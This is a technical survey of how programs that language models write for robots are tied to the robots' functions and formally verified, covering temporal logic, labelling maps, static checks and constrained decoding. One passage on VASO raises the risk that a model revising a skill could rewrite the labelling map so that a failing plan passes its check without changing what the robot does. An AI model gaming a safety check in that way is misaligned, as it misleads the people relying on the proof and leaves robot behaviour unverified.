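# Linking programs written by language models to an autonomous system's functions so that they can be formally verified

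## Programs written by language models, and what a formal check needs

A large language model produces text, including computer programs, in response to a request. Since 2022 roboticists have used such models to write programs that control robots. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the model takes this description and a list of the robot's functions and returns a short program that calls those functions. Some functions report on the surroundings, such as whether a pedestrian is in view. Others make the robot act, such as by driving, stopping or speaking.

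Formal verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule in every situation that a model of the system allows. Before a generated robot program can be verified, someone has to tie each function call to something the robot senses or does, because the rule is about pedestrians and motion while the program is text. This step is usually called grounding. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation that includes robots, describes physical grounding as the central bottleneck for code that controls machines, because code is discrete and symbolic, while a robot's motion is continuous and noisy and depends on calibration and contact.

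Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, developed a method for linking a program to an autonomous system's functions and then checking the program. The running example here is one of their robots, a ground robot that drives outdoors. It has a function that reports whether it sees a pedestrian, a function that publishes a velocity command (sends the drive system a speed and direction) and a function that stops it. The rule is that the robot must not publish a velocity command just after seeing a pedestrian.

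### Language models as robot programmers

In several planners that preceded the code-writing approach, a language model picked steps from a fixed menu of robot skills. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) objected that such a menu keeps the model out of the loop between perception and action. Planners of this kind can handle an instruction to put an apple down on an orange, but they do badly with an instruction to put the apple down when an orange comes into view, because that condition has to be checked inside the loop, where a program can include it.

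Their method gives a code-writing model (OpenAI's Codex, in most of the experiments) a prompt with two parts. The hints are import statements that name the available functions. The examples pair an instruction, written as a comment, with the code that carries it out. The user adds a new instruction as another comment, and the model continues the text in Python. For an instruction to move right until the robot sees an apple, the result is a loop:

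```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

Liang and colleagues used a language model without training it further for the robot. Before running a program the model has written, their system scans the text for import statements, special variables whose names begin with two underscores, and calls to Python's `exec` and `eval`. This scan protects the computer, but a program that drives the robot into a wall would still pass it.

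In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) address the problem that a model planning in free prose may name actions the robot does not have. If the model writes that the robot should reach in and pick up the jar of pickles, another component must map that sentence onto a command like "pick up jar". Their prompt therefore lists the robot's actions as import statements and the objects in the room as a Python list, followed by a few complete example programs. They tested it on ten household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-3 as the model and five runs per result. The programs reached every goal condition in 34% of executions, and the simulated agent could execute 84% of the actions in them. With a prompt that gave objects and example plans in prose, the figures were 0% and 36%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the gap in executable actions is wide. It matters for verification because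 a step can be grounded only if it matches one of the robot's functions.

Next came CodeBotler, an open-source tool for programming service robots, which Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) presented in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*. It provides eight Python functions for operating a robot, including `go_to`, `ask`, `pick` and `is_in_room`. When a program calls `go_to("lobby")`, CodeBotler passes the goal to the robot's own navigation software, so the same program can often run on different robots. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, describe the work since then as a move from one-shot code generation toward programs that are grounded, verifiable and able to correct themselves.

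Writing a program is now one of several ways a coding agent can control a robot. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) is a test that lets the agent control the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that 61% of sampled attempts in the standard setting used direct control, so at most 39% involved writing a program or training a policy instead.

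When a language model writes a program for a robot, the whole program exists before the robot moves, which is an advantage for anyone who wants guarantees. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) notes that in the original method, the running code determines what happens next without the model. When a model instead chooses each action as it goes, there is no finished plan to examine beforehand, so a safety check has to happen during or after the run.

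### Testing some runs, proving something about all of them

RoboEval, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests programs by running them in a simulator that has no physics, only lists of rooms, objects and people. The simulator runs each program from several starting situations. Each run leaves a trace, which is an ordered list of the robot functions the program called, with their arguments. RoboEval then checks the trace against a rule about order. If the task is to count the conference rooms that have no markers, the right final number is weak evidence that the program works, since a program could report it without checking the rooms. In a correct trace, the robot visits every conference room and checks for markers before it reports the number.

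RoboEval has 16 tasks, each worded in five ways, and Hu and colleagues generated 50 programs for each wording. One task, a poll of every office about snacks, has four starting situations. The testing is careful, and its rules are already written in temporal logic, but it can cover only a limited number of runs. A program that checks at each of 20 steps whether a pedestrian is in view can receive 2²⁰ different sequences of answers, a little over a million. If the program contains a loop that waits for a clear road, its runs have no maximum length, and no test suite can cover them all.

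Testing may miss a violation if nobody thought to stage the run that causes it. Yang, Ward and colleagues had a language model write a program for turning right at an intersection. The program stops for a pedestrian, then publishes a velocity command without checking again for pedestrians. A test with one pedestrian can pass, but the robot will drive at a second pedestrian who arrives just after the stop.

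A proof covers the case of the second pedestrian by using the structure of the program. The program has finitely many states (about to look, stopped, about to drive), and in each state a yes-or-no sensor can give only two answers. Checking every reachable combination of state and answer covers every run, however long, because a longer run only repeats combinations already checked.

Several program checkers exist for Python, but Yang, Ward and colleagues point out that the ones they found constrain the values of variables or look for run-time errors such as division by zero. Nothing in the Python language connects the string `detect_object("apple")` with an apple, so someone must first supply a vocabulary that the rule and the program share. The proof then covers only the program as that vocabulary describes it, and does not cover failures such as a camera missing a pedestrian.

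### The logical vocabulary

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) introduces the basic concepts to roboticists, using the example of a robot that moves around a floor with a kitchen, a lab and a meeting room.

An *atomic proposition* is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment and contains no "and", "or" or "not". Examples are "the robot is in the lab" and "there is a cup on the table", the second of which can change while the robot stands still. If AP is the set of all the propositions in use, a labelling map assigns to each state the subset of AP that is true there. A state in which the robot is in the lab and within range of the wifi router gets the label {lab, wifi}. The labels change as the robot moves, and the sequence of labels, such as {lab, wifi}{kitchen, wifi}{room, wifi}..., is a trace in the logical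 sense. Temporal logic deals only with such sequences, so its formulas cannot express anything the labels leave out, such as the robot's speed.

A *transition system* is a set of states, a set of permitted moves between them and a labelling map. For example, a traffic light can be modelled with two states, one labelled {green} and the other with the empty label, and a move in each direction between them.

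A *finite automaton*, in the form that Yang, Ward and colleagues use, adds a starting state and puts a condition on each move. Its transitions are triples (p, σ, p′): the automaton may go from state p to state p′ if the propositions in σ are exactly the ones that are true now. The instruction "wait until no car is coming, then cross" becomes a waiting state with two transitions, one that returns to the same state while a car is coming and one that leads to crossing when no car is coming. These two states describe waits of every possible length, so automata suit programs with loops. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a single finite sequence of actions, which is too narrow here because a program describes a whole set of sequences.

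Rules about traces need terms for time, and linear temporal logic is the standard language that provides them. The discussion below mostly uses two of its several operators.

- **X** ("next") moves the claim one step on. X φ is true at step i exactly when φ is true at step i + 1. For example, "kitchen → X room" means that if the robot is in the kitchen now, it is in the meeting room at the next step.
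- **G** ("globally", or always) extends the claim to the rest of the trace. G φ is true at step i exactly when φ is true at step i and at every later step. For example, "G wifi" means that the robot never leaves wifi range.

The order of these operators and "not" (written ¬) matters. G ¬epoxy requires the robot to stay off the epoxy floor at every step, while ¬G epoxy only requires it to be off that floor at some step. The rule in the running example uses both operators. It requires that, at every step, if the robot sees a pedestrian, it does not publish a velocity command at the next step.

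The meaning of "next step", written X in a formula, depends on how a robot's movement is divided into steps. Tumova and colleagues list three ways to divide it: a new step can begin whenever a label changes, whenever the robot enters a new cell of a map, or after each fixed interval of time. The same formula forbids different things under each, so a rule that uses X is incomplete until someone defines a step.

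The pedestrian rule is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Formally, a set of infinite traces P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with a *bad prefix*, a finite stretch that no continuation can bring back into P. In the running example, a pedestrian in view followed by a velocity command is a bad prefix of two steps. "The robot eventually reaches the kitchen", written F kitchen with F for "eventually", is not a safety property, because however long the robot has wandered, it might still get there. A formula that starts with G is not always a safety property either, since "every request eventually receives a response" starts with G but has no bad prefix.

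*Model checking* is an automatic procedure that decides whether every behaviour of a finite model satisfies a formula. For a safety property, it checks whether the model can produce a bad prefix. If no bad prefix is possible, the property holds for all runs. Otherwise, the tool returns a counterexample, a concrete sequence of steps that ends in the violation. For the right-turn program, the steps would be pedestrian seen, stop, another pedestrian in view, velocity published. Mature tools exist for model checking. Dantas and colleagues name SPIN and NuSMV, and the work described next uses NuSMV.

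### The step before: automata from plans in prose

The first attempt to check a language model's plans with such a tool used finite automata rather than programs. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) presented the algorithm, GLM2FSA, in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*. It turns a one-line task description into a finite automaton, and they describe it as the first to build automata from text generated by large language models.

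GLM2FSA sends the model a prompt such as "Steps for: Cross the road" and gets back a numbered list of sentences. An off-the-shelf parser marks the parts of speech and extracts verb phrases ("cross road") and a few keywords ("if", "wait", "after", "until"). The algorithm treats a verb phrase as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition. Each numbered step becomes a state, and the algorithm adds a final state that the automaton never leaves. A step without keywords leads unconditionally to the next one. At a step with "if", the automaton moves to the next state when the condition is true and otherwise stays in the same state. "Wait" produces the loop described above, and a phrase like "go to [2]" produces a jump to step 2.

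The user then supplies a transition system that describes the task's surroundings, and a formula. For the road with a traffic light, the formula required that an agent at the light eventually reach its goal, provided there is always a later moment with a green light and no car coming. This is not a safety property, because it requires something to happen eventually. The first automaton failed because GPT-3's steps did not include "approach pedestrian crossing", an action the user's model required. The user rewrote the prompt and got a list that most people would accept: approach the crossing, wait for green, look both ways, cross if no cars are coming. That version also failed the check in NuSMV. In the counterexample, the light turns green, then turns red while the agent waits for cars to pass, and the agent crosses on red. A third version, which requires a green light and an empty road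 at the same moment, passed.

The red-light case is good evidence for the approach because, as Yang, Gaglione and colleagues remark, a person reading the four steps could easily miss it. When they asked for more detailed substeps, the resulting automaton could send the agent across the road a second time, and the method caught this nonsensical behavior too.

A language model may describe one action in several ways, and the user's description of the surroundings may use its own vocabulary. A model checker treats "cross the road" and "walk across the road" as unrelated symbols. GLM2FSA dealt with this by querying the language model on whether each pair of phrases has the same effect, which takes 66 queries for twelve phrases. In a test on rebooting home internet equipment, GPT-3 classified disconnecting the router's power source and turning off the router as equivalent. That is reasonable for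 a router, but it would be false for a machine with a standby mode, and the checker would then prove something about a different plan. The logic after the matching is exact, but the matching is a guess by the same kind of system whose output is being checked. Opposites also cause trouble. The road-crossing automaton had separate propositions for cars coming and cars passing, and only the user's model of the surroundings could relate them.

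The other shortcoming was that a robot could not execute the resulting automata directly. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues describe their automata as controllers, and an automaton can serve as one if each of its output symbols triggers an action. Theirs output phrases like "look way" and "locate traffic light", so a programmer would have to write code for each phrase before a robot could follow the plan, and the proof would not cover that code. Yang, Ward and colleagues likewise criticize methods that start from natural-language plans because the autonomous system cannot directly execute what those methods verify.

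In a 2024 method, the language model writes a program, and the automaton is built from that program. A function such as `pedestrian_observed()` is spelled the same way in every call, so there are no synonyms to match. The robot executes the same program that the automaton was built from. A person still has to define what each function means in logic, once for each robot.

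## Defining the system's functions and what each one means in logic

Yang, Ward and colleagues describe an autonomous system in six parts, which its designer supplies before a language model writes any code:

- S, the sensing functions (they call these subscribing functions). Each takes text as input and returns 1 for true or 0 for false.
- E, the actuation functions (execution functions, in their terms). Each takes text as input and returns 0, which confirms only that the function ran.
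- AP_S, the atomic propositions for the sensing functions, such as "pedestrian".
- AP_E, the atomic propositions for the actuation functions, such as "publish velocity".
- F_C, the labelling map, which links functions to propositions.
- Φ, the safety specifications, which may use only propositions from AP_S and AP_E.

The propositions come in two sets because the program controls only one of them. The program determines when "publish velocity" is true, but whether "pedestrian" is true depends on the surroundings, so a check has to allow for "pedestrian" being either true or false.

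The action propositions describe commands, not their results. "Stop" is true when the program calls `stop()`, even if the robot is still rolling. A proof that uses these propositions is therefore about what the program commands the robot to do.

### The interface for three robots

Yang, Ward and colleagues fill in this description for two wheeled robots and a robot dog. In the rules below, ∧ means "and".

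| Robot | Sensing calls and propositions | Actuation calls and propositions | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor robot | `pedestrian_observed()`: pedestrian | `velocity_publisher()`: publish velocity; `stop()`: stop | G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity) |
| Indoor robot | `is_in_room("person")`: person; `is_in_room("backpack")`: backpack; `get_current_location()`: none | `ask(...)`: ask; `go_to(...)`: go | G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask) |
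| Robot dog | `person_observed()`: person; `target_observed()`: target | `navigate()`: navigate; `stop()`: stop; `signal()`: signal | G(person → X ¬navigate); G(¬person ∧ target → X ¬navigate); G(¬target → X ¬signal) |

The indoor robot's task is to fetch a backpack from the lounge. It has no arm, so it must ask someone to put the backpack in its basket, and the rule allows it to ask only when a person and the backpack are both in the room. This rule has no X, so it applies to the same step as the request, whereas the pedestrian rule applies to the step after the sighting.

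The robot dog has to find a target and send a signal. Its first two rules together let it navigate only if neither a person nor the target was in view one step earlier. The third lets it signal only if the target was in view one step earlier.

A rule can be checked only if the interface covers every proposition in it. For a later experiment with the outdoor robot, Yang, Ward and colleagues wrote rules that also mention "car" and "stop sign", but the interface they published for that robot has no function for either. A designer would have to add functions such as `car_observed()` before checking a program against those rules.

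One of these rules also shows how easy it is to write a formula incorrectly. The rule is G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop), where ∨ means "or". Taken literally, it forbids the robot to stop when it sees a stop sign and the road is clear. The aim was probably to prevent needless stops, in which case the ¬ before "stop sign" is a mistake, but a model checker would still apply the formula as written.

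### The same function with different arguments

Yang, Ward and colleagues formally define F_C as a map from functions to propositions, but add that it takes each function together with its input and output. The indoor robot needs this because its function `is_in_room` maps to either "person" or "backpack", depending on the argument. The map therefore has to work on function calls, and `is_in_room(x)` has no fixed meaning until x has a value.

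This causes trouble when a program puts the argument in a variable:

```
for item in ["person", "backpack"]:
    if is_in_room(item):
        ...
```

A tool that looks up each call in the map finds no entry for `is_in_room(item)`. Here it could replace the loop with two separate calls because the list is in the program, but this wouldn't work if `item` came from a user's spoken reply. The simplest solution is to accept only arguments written out as fixed strings.

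Function names don't fully solve the problem of synonyms, because synonyms can still appear in literal strings passed as arguments. For example, `is_in_room` accepts any text, so a language model may write `is_in_room("bag")`. The robot will look for a bag, but the map has no proposition for that call. A designer can list the permitted strings and reject any program that uses another.

Another option is to put the string inside a function that takes no argument. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a successor method in which a language model writes reusable robot skills, does this for a wheeled robot. It wraps the object detector's function, `yolo_listener(object_name)`, in `people_observed()`, which calls `yolo_listener("people")` and has the same name as its proposition. The string could still be wrong, for example if the detector's label is "person", but a reviewer has to check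 it in only one place.

The meaning of a call can also depend on where the robot is. `is_in_room("backpack")` refers to the room the robot is in at that moment, so the proposition "backpack" can become false because the robot drove away. A rule about the backpack being in the lounge would need a different proposition.

### Functions that do not fit the definitions

Two of the indoor robot's functions do not match the definitions of S and E. `get_current_location()` is listed as a sensing function, but it returns a place, not true or false. `ask()` is listed as an actuation function, but it returns a person's answer as well as making the robot speak.

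Both appear in a program that a language model wrote for the backpack task, which Yang, Ward and colleagues print. The program saves the robot's location, drives to the lounge and checks once for the backpack. If the backpack is there, the program enters a loop, and each time it finds a person in the room it runs these lines:

```
response = ask(...)
if response == "Yes":
    break
```

After a "Yes", the program leaves the loop and drives the robot back to the saved location.

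The lack of a proposition for `get_current_location()` doesn't matter here because the program uses the location only as an argument to `go_to` at the end, and every `go_to` call has the proposition "go", whatever its argument. The missing proposition would matter if the program chose what to do next by testing whether the robot was in the lounge.

The answer from `ask()` affects what happens next, but `ask()` always returns 0 under the definition of an actuation function. If a checker used that value, the answer would never equal "Yes", the loop would never end, and the drive back would never happen. The checker would miss any violation on the way back.

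Yang, Ward and colleagues draw automata for this program and a second version, and these automata have no proposition for the person's answer. Yet the violation they report depends on that answer. Someone takes the backpack but answers "no", so the robot stays in the loop and asks the next person about a backpack that has gone.

There are three ways to deal with such functions, and each has a cost.

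The function can be split in two, so that `ask()` remains an actuation function and a new sensing function, `answered_yes()`, reports the stored reply. A rule can then refer to the answer, for example by forbidding the robot to leave before someone has agreed. The prompt that Yang, Bhatt and colleagues use to generate skills requires a similar separation, with true-or-false functions for observations, control functions for actions and query functions for numbers. It also requires a global variable for any state the robot cannot observe directly. Unless `ask()` clears the stored reply, a "Yes" from one person will still count when the robot asks the next.

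A few yes-or-no questions can replace a function that has many possible outputs. Instead of `get_current_location()`, the robot could have `in_lounge()`, `in_office()` and so on. With five rooms, there are 32 combinations of true and false, but only five are possible if the robot is always in exactly one room. Someone has to exclude the other 27, or the checker may report a violation in which the robot is in two rooms at once.

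The checker can **treat the result as unknown** and follow both branches at the line that tests the answer. This needs no new functions. It is safe for a safety specification because it adds possible runs without removing any real ones, so if no run in the larger set breaks the rule, no real run does either. In the backpack program, the checker covers the "no" answer that leads to the violation.

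Treating a result as unknown causes false alarms. Suppose a robot asks whether a room is safe and enters only after a "Yes". If the checker treats the answer as unknown, it has no way to connect a "Yes" with a safe room, so it will report a violation of a rule against entering unsafe rooms even if everyone answers truthfully.

### How much detail to include

The outdoor robot uses a single proposition, "publish velocity", for all velocity commands. This keeps the rule short, but `velocity_publisher(0, 0)`, which tells the robot to stand still, also counts as "publish velocity". A program that uses this command to stop for pedestrians would therefore fail the check. Driving toward a pedestrian and backing away also map to the same proposition.

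Yang, Bhatt and colleagues split the same function into `forward()`, `backward()`, `stop()`, `turn_left()` and `turn_right()`. One of their rules forbids the robot from going forward just after it sees an obstacle, but allows it to turn away. However, each wrapper sends fixed values, such as a forward speed of 0.3 with no turning, so a program limited to these wrappers cannot send a command that drives and turns at once.

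More sensing propositions also make the check larger. Yang, Ward and colleagues build an environment model with one state for each combination of sensed propositions, so two propositions give four states, ten give 1,024 and twenty give just over a million. Extra action propositions do not enlarge this model, because the program sets their values, but a designer still has to define each one.

The designer also has to choose a level of detail for time. A call to `go_to("lounge")` has one proposition, "go", even if the drive takes several minutes. If a person steps in front of the robot during the drive, the program makes no call that would register it. The designer could replace `go_to` with one function that starts the drive and another that reports arrival, so that the program can check the robot's sensors on the way. The generated programs would then be longer, with more places for mistakes.

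Some rules set numerical limits. For a quadcopter, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues set a maximum altitude of 10 metres, a maximum speed of 1 metre per second and a maximum change in velocity between commands of 1 metre per second. The plan lists a velocity for each second, with north, east and downward components. No single function call corresponds to "altitude below 10 metres", so the labelling map has to calculate the altitude from the commands so far.

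These calculations may use commanded values where a reader would expect measurements. On the wheeled robot, `speed()` returns the last forward or backward speed that the program commanded. A check that the speed stays below 0.5 therefore cannot account for the robot rolling faster down a slope.

### Maps written by a designer and maps written by a model

In the 2024 method, a designer writes the map, which has only three entries for the outdoor robot. Writing it takes more work when commands are numbers, as they are for the quadcopter, or when robots often gain new functions.

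In VASO, a language model writes the labelling map as part of each skill. A skill has three components: the global specifications, a local rule that describes what the skill should do, and the labelling map combined with a template for plans. F_C gives one proposition for a call, while VASO's map takes the state of an execution at time t and returns the set of all propositions that are true then. A single velocity command to the quadcopter can therefore determine whether propositions about its speed, change in velocity and altitude are true.

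The model receives the robot's functions and global specifications and writes Python functions whose names match the propositions. Nobody proves that these functions are correct, so Yang, Bhatt and colleagues describe their guarantee as "conditioned on the correctness of proposition alignments" and list the unverified map between propositions and functions as a limitation.

In one example, a wrong map leads to a wrong proof. The quadcopter's speed should combine all three components of its velocity, but a faulty function leaves out the vertical one. For the command (0.8, 0.6, −0.5), it calculates √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0, which is within the limit. The true speed is √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, which is over it. The model checker works correctly in both cases, but the plan passes with the faulty map and fails with one written by hand.

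The printed part of the quadcopter's map seems to contain another mistake. It calculates altitude by adding up the downward velocities, so the number falls as the drone climbs and no climb could break the 10-metre limit. The paper's check did catch a plan that climbed too high, so the version it used presumably had the right sign. A reader could easily miss this mistake in a short and otherwise sensible function.

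To find out how much such errors matter, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues compared maps written by a model with maps written by hand, which they treated as correct. GPT-5-nano wrote the skills, including the maps, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the plans. The full evaluation covered the wheeled robot and the quadcopter, with 11 specifications. They measured a safety score, the share of specifications that a plan satisfies. Using the model's maps instead of the handwritten ones reduced the final score by less than 1%.

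That result supports using automatic maps for their intended purpose of producing feedback to improve skills, where an occasional wrong verdict does little damage. It gives weaker support for relying on any particular proof, because an average can hide a serious error in one proposition. Six of the 11 specifications concern the quadcopter. If a faulty map wrongly passed one of those six in 5% of plans, the average score over the six would change by only 0.8 percentage points, yet one plan in twenty would break a rule despite passing the check for it. The comparison also depends on using the hand-written map to score both sets of plans, since a map that is too lenient gives its own plans a higher score.

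A further risk in VASO is that the language model that revises a skill after a plan fails can also change the skill's labelling map. A revision could therefore make the check pass by changing what a proposition means, without changing what the robot does. There is no sign that this happened in either worked example, since the revision that led to a pass changed the plan template. But a designer who wants a guarantee against it could have a person review the map and then lock it before the revisions begin. The map for the wheeled robot is about 25 lines long, so the review would not take much time.

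A third source of meanings is the sensor data a robot collects as it repeats a given set of skills. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks* describes building the abstractions from this data. This ties the symbols to what the sensors recorded, but the robot must already be able to perform the skills, and someone still has to connect the symbols to the words in a safety rule.

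### Recording what a skill needs and what it changes

F_C connects a call with a proposition at the moment of the call. It does not record what the call requires beforehand or what should be true afterward. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, keep this information in an ontology, a structured record of things and the relations between them. For each skill and robot, their system, RECENT, retrieves:

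- the capabilities the skill requires, such as a type of gripper or sensor;
- the preconditions, such as a visible object and a clear workspace;
- the expected effects, such as a change in an object's position;
- the basic functions this robot has for carrying out the skill.

Only the list of functions depends on the robot. The ontology also records which skills and capabilities require, provide or can replace others. When a skill moves to a new robot, RECENT compares what the skill requires with what the robot has, and a small language model edits only the calls that do not fit the new robot. In simulated manipulation tasks, RECENT with a 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate 58.81 percentage points higher than *Code as Policies* with a model of the same size, and within 6.58 points of *Code as Policies* with the much larger GPT-5.2-Codex.

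Choi and colleagues check each skill by running it on a reference robot, such as a Franka Emika Panda arm. They test the preconditions where they can and compare the results with the expected effects. These tests have the same limits as any finite set of runs, but their records could also be useful for a proof. The backpack rule amounts to a precondition that a person and the backpack must be in the room before the program calls `ask()`. The robot dog's third rule is a precondition for `signal()`. If an ontology stored these conditions as propositions, a tool could write the formulas from them.

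The effects would connect `go_to("lounge")` with being in the lounge afterward, which nothing in the 2024 interface does. A checker with this information could rule out some impossible runs and so raise fewer false alarms. But an expected effect may not happen, for example if the lounge door is closed, and a proof that relied on it would not cover that case.

Replacing one function with another may also require changing the labelling map. If a new robot has no `stop()` function, an ontology might list a zero velocity command as a substitute. Either one would keep the robot still, but the outdoor robot's map labels the new command "publish velocity". A program that stops correctly for a pedestrian would then fail the check until someone gave the zero velocity command its own proposition.

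## Getting the model to write programs that use only those functions

The designer now has a list of functions with a logical meaning for each, and the language model has to write a program that calls only those functions. Even one call to another function leaves part of the program out of the formal model. For example, if the outdoor robot's program calls `slow_down()`, which the robot does not have, no proposition describes that line. Python will also stop with an error when it reaches the call, possibly while the robot is moving.

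### What goes into the prompt

The prompt usually gives each function's signature (its name, inputs and output), a short description and sometimes an example of its use. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on writing programs for simulated robot arms. They first gave the models signatures, along with descriptions that stated the type and shape of every input and output. Many programs from the open-source models failed to compile, so Fu and colleagues added usage examples, and almost every model improved.

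Examples also show the model which parts of Python to use. If every example consists of plain `if` and `while` statements around permitted calls, the model will often continue in that style, but the examples don't guarantee that it will.

### How the output goes wrong

Some mistakes stop a program from running, such as calling a function that doesn't exist or writing `velocity_publisher("slow")` when the function expects two numbers. Others let the program run but make its verification unreliable. For example, a model might import Python's `time` module and write `time.sleep(5)` after a velocity command. The robot may then drive for five seconds without checking its sensors, and no proposition represents the wait.

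Hidden state is harder to spot. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote Python controllers for a simulated steel rolling mill. Some programs stored an earlier command as an attribute of the controller function (`heuristic.prev_hr = val`), and another kept its state in a global variable. Such a program can respond differently to the same sensor readings, so an automaton that represents it needs extra states for the stored value. A stored number can have too many possible values to represent this way.

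Rates for each kind of mistake are hard to find. Fu and colleagues report how many programs run, which doesn't distinguish an invented function from a missing bracket. Siboni and colleagues give more detail. In one series of 160 attempts, with up to three repairs allowed in each, the model produced 156 controllers.

A program that runs may still be impossible to translate into constraints that a solver can check. Siboni and colleagues audited 174 controllers with a tool that translates Python into constraints for Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The tool could not translate 76 of the programs (44%) for a rule about waiting times, or 127 (73%) for a rule about rolling speed. It could not translate any of them for a rule about the slab's thickness, because every program picked its thickness reduction from an array of permitted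 values.

When an early version of the tool could not translate a new value for a variable, it kept the old one. It therefore "proved" that 63 programs obey the thickness rule, although at least one of them breaks it. A translator should treat code it cannot translate as unknown or reject the program, but never skip the code.

### Checking the syntax tree

A static check can catch many of these mistakes before the robot moves. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which each call, loop and assignment is a node, and the checker visits every node without running anything. For the outdoor robot, the check on calls takes a few lines:

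```
ARGS = {"pedestrian_observed": 0, "velocity_publisher": 2, "stop": 0}

for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(program)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
        name = getattr(node.func, "id", None)
        if node.keywords or ARGS.get(name) != len(node.args):
            reject(node)
```

`ARGS` holds the number of arguments for each permitted function. The code rejects `slow_down()` because it is not in `ARGS`, `velocity_publisher(0.5)` because an argument is missing, and `time.sleep(5)` because a call through a module has no simple name to look up. It also rejects `range(20)`, so a designer who wants counted loops must add `range` to `ARGS`.

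The checker has to reject any assignment or definition that reuses a permitted name, because a program can use only names on the list and still change what they mean. After the line `stop = pedestrian_observed`, every call to `stop()` checks for a pedestrian without stopping the robot, while the labelling map still assigns the call the proposition "stop". A model might also write `def pedestrian_observed(): return False` as a placeholder for a function to be supplied separately.

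Siboni and colleagues run 29 static checks in eight categories. The structural checks flag wrong signatures, missing return statements, global state and class definitions. The security checks flag imports, file access, `exec` and `eval`. Other checks flag unguarded divisions, branches that return nothing, and controllers that ignore the slab's thickness. The full audit, which also includes proofs and tests, takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program, so it can run on every draft.

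Static checks also flag harmless code. In the run that produced the best controller, the model started defining small helper functions partway through, and the check on permitted names did not recognise them. The audit of all 174 controllers produced many warnings but no errors.

The same pass over the tree can enforce a restricted subset of Python by listing the permitted node types. A subset for robot programs might allow `if`, `while`, permitted calls, `and`, `or`, `not` and loops over fixed lists, which should keep programs within what the translator supports. Banning helper functions would simplify translation further, but Fu and colleagues found that capable models routinely write their own. A tool can allow helpers by replacing each call with the helper's body, as long as the helper does not call itself.

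### Masking forbidden output, or asking again

Constrained decoding prevents mistakes while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero before the model chooses. For example, if the grammar contains only the outdoor robot's functions, a model that has written `if ped` can only complete it as `if pedestrian_observed()`. According to *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), most work on constrained decoding deals with syntax or with meaning in text alone, so it does not account for the state of a robot's surroundings.

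Masking needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. It can also make the model choose a poor substitute. If the model was about to write `slow_down()`, the mask forces it to write a permitted call instead, which might be `stop()` or another velocity command. The finished program calls only functions that exist, but it may not do the task.

The alternative is to send back an error message, such as "line 4: slow_down is not available", and ask for a new program. Fu and colleagues returned Python's printed output and error messages after each attempt, and success rose for most models. However, their simulator did not reset between attempts, so each new program started from the state the failed one had left. A static check avoids this problem because it reports errors before the program runs.

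Telling the model to check its own work more carefully did not help. Fu and colleagues tried a prompt that told it to act as a debugger and accept nothing without evidence. Average success over seven tasks fell from 68.3% to 65.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

### Permitted functions and permitted behaviour

A program that uses only permitted functions can still do the wrong thing. Fu and colleagues give an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had to put a red cube on a green one. Its program finds both cubes, moves the gripper above the green cube and opens the gripper. Every function it calls exists, but the program never picks up the red cube. After training on the outcomes of simulated runs, the model included the grasp in its programs, and its success rate at stacking rose from 4% to 44%.

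Limiting a model to the available functions makes its programs checkable, but whether a program obeys a safety rule depends on the order of the calls and on what the robot senses between them. The training reward in *SLoSa* (2026), a project on small models for robot planning, has separate levels for output that cannot be parsed, steps whose preconditions do not hold, safety violations and missed goals.

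Constrained decoding can also enforce a safety rule, if the mask comes from the rule. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for plans, which are lists of steps such as "Goto B". The user's instruction contains the rules in English, so SELP first translates them into temporal logic.

SELP translates each instruction into a logical formula many times, because a single translation might be wrong. A language model explains and rewords the instruction in 20 ways, and a model trained on 22,662 pairs of sentences and formulas writes 10 formulas for each version. A tool called Spot then groups the 200 formulas by logical meaning, and SELP uses a formula from the largest group.

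Suppose the instruction is that after visiting A, the robot must visit B in the next step. Most of the formulas contain G(A → X B). One rewording omits the word "next". The vote discards its formula, F(A ∧ F B), which requires only that the robot visit A at some point and B at some later point.

Voting raised the share of correct formulas from 88.4% to 98.0% for instructions to a drone, and from 87.4% to 95.2% for instructions about moving blocks. Wu and colleagues argue that the majority answer is very likely to be right if the model is right more than half the time. This is true if the errors are independent, but samples from one model can share a misreading, particularly of an ambiguous instruction, and voting will then select the wrong formula.

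SELP turns the winning formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Take the rule that the robot must not visit A before B, written ¬A U B, where U means "until". The masking then works as follows:

1. The model has written "Goto" and gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. It picks A.
2. SELP tries "Goto A" in the automaton. The step leads to a state with no path to an accepting state, so no continuation could satisfy the rule.
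3. SELP sets the probability of A to zero and rescales the others. B rises to 0.19 / 0.25 = 0.76, and D to 0.16.
4. The model picks again and gets B. The automaton allows this step, and the model goes on to the next one.

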